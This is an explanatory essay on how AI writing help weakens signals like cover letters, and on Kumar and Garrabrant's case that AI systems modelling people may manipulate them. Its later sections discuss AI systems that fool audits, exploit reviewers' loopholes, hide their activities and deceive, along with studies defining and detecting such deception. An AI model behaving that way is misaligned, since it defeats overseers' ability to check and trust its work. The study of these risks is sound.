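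| Share of papers with AI help | Complex papers published | Plain papers published |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30% |
| One in five | 34.5% | 30% |
| Half | 28% | 30% |

When text generators have helped write one paper in five, complex prose loses more than half its value as a sign of a good paper. When they have helped write half the papers, it becomes a slightly bad sign.

Kusumegi and colleagues write that complex machine-made language often disguises weak work. In their data, reviewers gave these papers lower scores, so the disguise did not work very well on them. Reviewers read beyond the abstract and can judge the methods and results. A reader choosing what to read from a list of abstracts would be easier to mislead.

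### When help with writing hides ability

Writing help does not always destroy information. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, treat the quality of a job application or business pitch as a sum:

quality = effort + expertise + boost from AI + noise.

In their model everyone puts in the same effort, so a reader can subtract its effect. A boost of the same size for everyone would also be harmless, because the reader could subtract that too. Information is lost when the boost differs between people in a way the reader cannot see.

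Let *E*, *B* and *N* be the variances of expertise, boost and noise, and let *C* be the covariance between expertise and boost, which is positive if experts gain more from AI and negative if they gain less. The share of the variation in expertise that remains hidden from the reader is

1 − (*E* + *C*)² / (*E* × (*E* + *B* + 2*C* + *N*)).

Setting *E* and *N* to 1 gives these illustrative results.

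| Help from AI | Expertise that remains hidden |
|---|---|
| None, or equal for everyone | 50% |
| Uneven, but unrelated to expertise (*B* = 1, *C* = 0) | 67% |
| Greater for non-experts (*B* = 1, *C* = −0.5) | 88% |
| Greater for experts (*B* = 1, *C* = 0.5) | 44% |

Cowgill and colleagues then ran experiments in which jobseekers and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT. They compared each writer's known experience with what employers and investors inferred from the pitch. Access to ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4–9%, and it helped less expert writers slightly more. But among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more, and evaluators judged them more accurately than without it, presumably because their English had made their expertise harder to see.

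### Turning to harder evidence

These findings support an objection to the idea that generic cues can defeat wary people. Once readers discount a cue that has become easy to copy, it stops working for the mimics, and readers can look at things that are harder to copy, such as past work, ratings or tests.

Cui and colleagues found that employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to reputation, whose link with callbacks grew by 22%. Access to the writing tool seemed to raise a worker's chance of a callback by about 5%, but this gain did not hold up in further checks. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most but did not get them more interviews, because the improvements were mainly in standard passages that recruiters cared less about. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiments, evaluators became 6–9% more interested in costlier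 evidence, such as background checks, when writers could use ChatGPT.

In 2024, though, Freelancer.com employers still valued a better letter about as much as a $15 price cut, although better letters no longer went with better work. The comparison of letters with work covers only 1,659 completed or attempted jobs, and employers may have liked tailored letters for other reasons. If they had no such reasons, a bluffer could still profit from a better letter even though it no longer indicated better work.

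The political scientist James Fearon's *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* shows how far checking can hold mimicry down. A target loses *l* by accepting a mimic and can pay *d* to check someone, but a mimic survives a check with probability *p*. Checking is worthwhile if the share of mimics among those who show the cue is greater than

*d* / (*l* × (1 − *p*)).

Suppose a check costs an employer $10, hiring a bluffer loses her $100, and checks catch 80% of bluffers. Checking is then worthwhile if more than 10 / (100 × 0.8) = 12.5% of impressive applicants are bluffing. Above that share, employers will check more and fewer people will bluff, while below it, employers will check less and more people will bluff. With 600 able applicants and 400 unable ones, this settles at about 86 bluffers, regardless of how badly they want the job. If hiring a bluffer lost the employer $200, there would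 be only 40.

This balance holds only if employers check some applicants and not others. If there are too few potential bluffers to make checking worthwhile, employers check nobody and all the bluffers get through. If enough people bluff even when they expect a check, employers check everybody.

Where the balance holds, cheaper imitation doesn't change the number of bluffers, but employers have to pay for more checks to keep it steady. Text generators may stop the balance from holding. A freelancer who sends a machine-written letter spends almost nothing, and usually loses nothing if an employer detects the bluff. All 400 unable applicants might as well try, since any of them could pass a check. Employers would then have to check all 1,000 applicants, at a cost of $10,000, and 80 bluffers would still pass. Fearon's result that mimicry can stay rare therefore depends on mimics having something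 to lose.

It also depends on targets knowing how good their checks are. Fearon points out that successful mimics usually leave no trace, so targets may overestimate their ability to spot mimics and check too little.

### What honest people lose

When readers stop trusting a cue, they protect themselves but hurt people who showed it honestly. Cui and colleagues found that the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% in letters written with the platform's tool, and by 36% even in other letters. Some of those other letters may have been written with ChatGPT, which the researchers could not detect. Employers could not detect it either, so a worker who had spent ten minutes on a letter had no way to prove it.

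Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect by modelling the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removing all the information that letters gave employers. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Among able workers, hiring fell most, by 24%, for those who needed to charge more, because they had relied on good letters to justify their price. Average wages fell by 5%, but employers were no worse off, since the lower wages made up for the weaker workers.

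These results come from a simulated market in which letters carry no information, whereas real letters kept some influence. Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many jobs workers completed or what the jobs paid. Overall hiring barely fell in the simulation either. The main change there was in who got the jobs, which Cui and colleagues could not measure because they had no estimate of each worker's ability.

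Ratings are an imperfect replacement for letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a worker's visible characteristics, including reputation, explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Ratings also disadvantage workers with no past jobs on the platform, who could once write a careful letter but now have less evidence to offer employers. Cui and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for first-time jobseekers and college applicants, who may have no record at all.

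The old cue was also unfair to some honest people, such as biologists who write English as a second language and had to work harder for the same polish. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopting a language model was associated with an 89% rise in output among authors in the biology repository who had Asian names and worked at Asian institutions, compared with 40% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. They warn that editors who can no longer rely on prose may turn to an author's reputation or university, which would undo part of this gain.

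Readers could also leave the checking to software, and Kusumegi and colleagues suggest tools that look for inconsistent methods and verify a paper's claims. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), a study of peer review, gives reason to doubt the simplest version, in which a language model writes the whole review. Such reviews gave higher scores than human reviewers did to papers of every quality, and their scores barely rose as the papers got better. A reviewer like that would let weak papers through without helping good ones.

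Disclosure may help honest writers. *Labor market signals* reports that recruiters valued good human-written letters more highly after learning that applicants were using language models. Honest applicants benefit only if recruiters can identify those letters.

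## Whether knowing what people trust counts as a model of people

A freelancer who sends a machine-written cover letter may know nothing about the employer except what employers in general like to read. Whether this knowledge counts as a model of people matters for a proposal for building advanced AI. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argued that safety researchers should put more effort into artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, that works well without human models. Kumar was then at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

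### Why a system that models people is harder to check

People find it hard to write down exactly what they want, so much AI safety research tries to have systems learn it from what people say, do or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to evaluate things, such as approving whatever looks good after a limited inspection. A human model captures the procedures, so a system that aims at approval may find outputs that people approve of but don't want on reflection. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once somebody optimises for it.

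Their main example is an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its developers first test it on made-up cities, and the designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and figures. If the system has no human model, its designs probably look good because they are good. If it has one, it may have chosen a design partly for how it would affect the people checking it, and bad designs that look good may be easier to produce than good ones. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject, so that her mark reflects how well she passes exams, which is not quite the same as what she knows.

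The developers need an independent audit, a check that the system has not in effect prepared for. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this independence using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The more information a system's outputs share with human judgement, the less human judgement can reveal about whether those outputs are good.

Kumar and Garrabrant have the same worry about behaviour that nobody plans to audit. A system with a good psychological model of people could work out what mistakes they might make and what loopholes they might overlook, which would help it manipulate them or hide its activities. They describe human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error in building a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them. They add that a cruder bug, such as a wrong plus or minus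 sign, might make a system meant to satisfy human preferences work to frustrate them, while a puzzle-solving system with the same bug would only be bad at puzzles.

### What a predictor of approval contains

Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is a machine-learning model that accurately predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome. Such a model can represent a population without representing any individual, like the reward models that developers use to train chatbots.

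The selected online profiles and the chatbots trained on pooled ratings are strong evidence that preventing an AI from learning about particular people would not make it safe, because neither the selection nor the training used information about the people who were later misled. If anything, these cases support Kumar and Garrabrant's warning, which already covers a predictor of general approval.

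It is harder to say whether a system could mislead people without any information about them. It could occasionally do so by luck. Doing so reliably requires its outputs to match what people trust more often than they would by chance, and something must have produced that match. But a system can carry information about people without containing anything we would normally call a model.

Suppose a program writes planning proposals for many towns. Reviewers in half of the towns like detailed maps, and those in the other half like cost tables. The program has a switch for each town that determines which to include, and staff flip the switch when reviewers keep rejecting its work. At first the switches are random, so their positions say nothing about the reviewers. Once 90% of them are right, the mutual information between a switch and its town's taste is

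1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits,

where 1 bit would mean that every switch was right. The program now carries information about its reviewers, but all that information is in the position of the switches, much as a cuckoo's egg carries information about its host. Anyone who searched the program for a representation of people would find nothing that looked like one.

Garrabrant has since said that mutual information is not quite the measure he has in mind, and that the right concept may not exist yet. So even the proposal's supporters have not settled where to draw the line between carrying information and having a model.

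### How information about people gets in

Developers commonly put this information into their models on purpose. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, the models learn first from human writing and then from feedback. Each stage supplies something a deceiver could use.

Human-written text contains examples of people persuading and manipulating each other. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that novels are full of such examples, which developers would struggle to filter out because manipulation can be subtle. Some evidence, which other researchers dispute, suggests that language models learn to infer the hidden states of the people who wrote their training text. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a virtual world to be much less likely to develop models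 of people than one trained on text and video.

Feedback adds information about what people approve of, such as an assured tone, although nobody has to tell the chatbot that people respect authority.

Tests and tasks also reveal something about the people who design them. Transit networks are for people to use, so it is hard to describe a transit problem without saying something about those people. Kumar and Garrabrant add that abstract puzzles contain information about whoever made them. A test can reveal more if its designer wants it to resemble human judgement, as Wen and colleagues did in their programming experiment.

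Finally, information can enter through what developers reject. If an audit finds a flaw in a design the system produced, the developers will probably change the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favours versions whose flaws the audit misses. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation, because it happens outside the system's own search for good outputs. They consider it weaker than optimisation inside the system, which can happen far more often when the system has a human model.

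The difference could be large. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so developers who submit ten versions for approval receive at most ten bits from the verdicts, enough to pick one option out of 1,024. The general reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment learned from 38,716 choices between two answers, which could carry up to one bit each, although inconsistent raters would supply far less information. Auditors who explain their objections give the developers more than one bit each time, so more helpful audits make the outer loop stronger.

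The outer loop can also be large if a company runs it for years. Carroll and colleagues suggest that repeatedly retraining and adjusting a recommender system could push it towards long-term manipulation that raises profits, even if each version optimises only for short-term results.

Another option, considered in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, is to withhold facts about people and about the training process, so that a system cannot easily predict what a person would say and has to answer questions honestly instead. According to the post, this probably would not work, because training a system to answer people's questions may already give it enough information to infer how they see the world. A method that depends on keeping facts secret also becomes less safe as the system becomes more capable.

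### How much an audit loses

A made-up example shows why an audit's independence matters. Suppose half of a system's designs are bad, and the audit accepts 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, it accepts 450 good and 50 bad, so 10% of the accepted designs are bad.

Now suppose developers train the system to pass the audit, and this raises the pass rate of bad designs to 60%. The audit then accepts 300 bad designs along with the 450 good ones, so 40% of the accepted designs are bad. The 50-point rise in the pass rate is larger than any Wen and colleagues measured.

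If the developers instead throw away every rejected design and have the unchanged system produce a new one, the pass rates stay the same, so rejecting designs does not by itself spoil the audit. However often they do this, 10% of the accepted designs will be bad.

In practice, developers usually revise rejected designs. Of the 500 rejected here, 450 are bad and 50 are good. Suppose the developers rework all 500 until the audit accepts them, and that half of the repairs to bad designs fix the problem, the other half only hide it, and the good designs stay good.

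| What developers do | Good designs accepted | Bad designs accepted | Bad share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard rejected designs | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| Train the system to pass the audit | 450 | 300 | 40% |
| Revise rejected designs until they pass | 725 | 275 | 27.5% |

Revising failed designs leaves fewer bad ones among those accepted than discarding them does only if fewer than one repair in nine merely hides the fault. Whether outer-loop optimisation is mild therefore depends on whether the developers understand why a design failed. If they know only that the auditors disliked it, they may change what the auditors disliked without removing the fault.

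Training against a check can also do some good. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a forum post about tests for whether an AI system has the goals its developers intended, points out that training on such a test may increase the share of good systems as well as weaken the test. The net effect follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form:

odds of good after passing = odds of good before × (pass rate of good / pass rate of bad).

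With the audit intact, the odds that a passing design is good are 1 × (0.9 / 0.1) = 9 to 1. Training against the audit lowers the ratio of pass rates to 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. To keep the odds at 9 to 1, the training would have to raise the share of good designs from 50% to about 86%, which is odds of 6 to 1. That is a large improvement, but a smaller one would be enough if the audit lost less accuracy.

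Another objection in the post is that successive attempts are not independent. The same developers, with the same blind spots, usually produce all of them, so each failure is a reason to think their designs are worse than they hoped. For example, the developers might think it equally likely that 50% or only 10% of their designs are good. If their first design passes the audit, there is a 21% chance that it is bad. If three designs fail and the fourth passes, the chance that the fourth is bad is about 35%. The audit is as accurate as before, but the three failures show that the developers are probably not very good at designing.

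### What people lose by leaving themselves out

A system that knows little about people may also be hard to supervise. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher who was at DeepMind in 2021, agrees that avoiding human models would make manipulation less likely, but thinks the drawbacks are too great. He hopes that people can oversee how an AI system reasons as well as what it produces. Doing so teaches the system something about how they think and what they will accept. If they judge only the results, the system can know less about them, but it may learn strange ways of reasoning that nobody notices.

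Shah thinks the task matters more than the source of feedback in determining whether a system models people. A marketing system has to model people no matter who trains it, while a physics system mostly doesn't. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that AI can do some scientific work with little knowledge of people. He doubts this approach would scale to general scientific reasoning, which is much easier to learn from humans. A sufficiently capable science system might also start studying people on its own if its goals gave it a reason to seek resources they control.

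Garrabrant accepts that both approaches have serious risks and wants researchers to explore both, partly because so few work on avoiding human models. By 2021 he had also come to put more weight on a different argument. He thinks researchers might one day be able to look inside a system and tell whether it is thinking about physics or about people. He is much less hopeful that they could tell whether a system thinking about people was trying to help or manipulate them, so he would rather forbid it to think about people at all.

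That rule would catch a deceiver like Barbara, who works out what Andy will believe. It might miss a system whose persuasive manner came from selection. Such a system could answer a physics question in an assured tone because raters had rewarded that tone, even if it reasoned only about physics. Removing approval from its training would prevent this, but inspecting it only for thoughts about people would not.

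Other critics deny that modelling people is close to manipulating them. One gives the example of a police data analyst who wants to predict from past records which crimes detectives will solve, so that they can concentrate on those. The critic argues that it would be absurd to stop the analyst because the model is close in design to a system that plans the perfect crime. The example does show that most models of human behaviour are harmless by themselves, but a criminal could use the analyst's model to choose the crime least likely to be solved. Jakesch and colleagues' classifiers likewise only predicted people's judgments until the researchers used them to select profiles.

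The same critic argues that any AI system that acts in the real world will learn about people anyway, so researchers will have to solve the resulting problems. Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this, including that it is unclear how to make good use of a system without human models and that modelling people may be the best way to perform well at many tasks.

### Whether deception needs an intention

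An egg that fools a bird and an actor who fools an audience both produce a false belief, but many people would say only the actor deceives. Philosophers commonly define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025).

Computer scientists have tried to make the intention testable. Francis Ward and colleagues proposed a definition that refers only to behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) explain it with a small game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and it can defend or retreat. A target sees its choice and decides whether to attack, wanting to do so only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gains 2 points if the target doesn't attack and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

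The signaller does best by always defending. Since 90% of defenders are strong, the target does best to leave them alone, so a weak signaller that defends gets 2 points instead of the 1 it would get by retreating. It deceives the target about being strong if three conditions hold:

1. The signaller intentionally causes the target's decision. If the target were never going to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and collect 3 points, so it must be defending in order to prevent an attack.
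2. The target has a false belief. It acts as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and would have acted differently if it had seen that the signaller was weak.
3. The signaller does not hold that belief itself.

Nothing here requires the signaller to represent a particular target. One policy works on every target that reasons sensibly about the odds.

Sahbane and colleagues also tried to prevent this deception by training the signaller as if its actions could not influence the target, and it became honest. In a second game, where the signaller could gain only by telling the target something, the same training left it unable to learn anything useful. A toy example proves little about advanced AI, but Kumar and Garrabrant expect that systems without human models will be similarly difficult to put to use.

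The definition applies to agents, meaning systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. A cuckoo would not change her eggs if hosts changed their standards, though her descendants' eggs might change. A language model whose training has finished is similar, unless it reasons about its readers as it writes. So whether either counts as deceiving depends on whether we treat the process that shaped it as part of the agent.

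Other researchers define deception without reference to intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) borrows from research on animal signals and counts a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to form a false belief and act in a way that benefits the signaller. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) does much the same, because nobody has settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) calls an algorithm deceptive if it causes someone to accept a false proposition but does not itself operate as though the proposition were true.

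Manipulation raises the same question. Carroll and colleagues describe it in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and treat deception as a special case of it. They say a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They find that nobody agrees on how to measure intent, but that under a definition without it, a system would count as manipulative if it did something covert and harmful once while trying out random actions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them.

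The table applies three of these tests to the cases.

| Case | Planned to mislead | Intention shown by behaviour | False belief that benefits the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing advisers and freelancers, and the actor who played Dr Fox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cuckoo eggs | No | Only if the lineage is the agent | Yes |
| GPT-3's wrong medical answers | No sign of it | No | No, GPT-3 gained nothing |
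| Profiles selected to look human | Only by the researchers | Only by the researchers | Yes, for whoever posts them |
| Persuasive wrong answers after RLHF | Unknown | Only if training is part of the agent | Yes, if reward is a benefit |
| False claims in political conversations | Apparently not | Unclear | Yes, if they helped to persuade |

The definitions disagree about most of these cases, but none depends on whether the deceiver represents a particular person. Even planning to mislead requires only an expectation of how people will respond, which a population-level model can supply. Carroll and colleagues also cite Baron's looser view that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. That view would cover a developer who trains a chatbot on approval without checking what earns it.

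Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against inferring a motive from a misleading result. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit the trade. A quarter of the time it announces that it will trade and won't admit it, which looks like deceit even though the two flips are independent. He argues that researchers can show a model is sensitive to the benefit of misleading someone by checking whether it favours a falsehood more strongly when the falsehood is beneficial. A model that denies trades it made but never confesses to trades it didn't make would pass this test.

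Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, reports mixed results in a preprint on experiments with two families of open models. Some behaviour that looked deceptive arose without the mechanism it seemed to imply. But other tests showed that what the recipient knew could change how strongly a model preferred a deceptive answer. Such a model responds to what a particular listener knows, at least when it is given that information. Shkolnikov adds that this doesn't show the model came up with the deceptive strategy itself, since its training data or the prompt may have supplied it.
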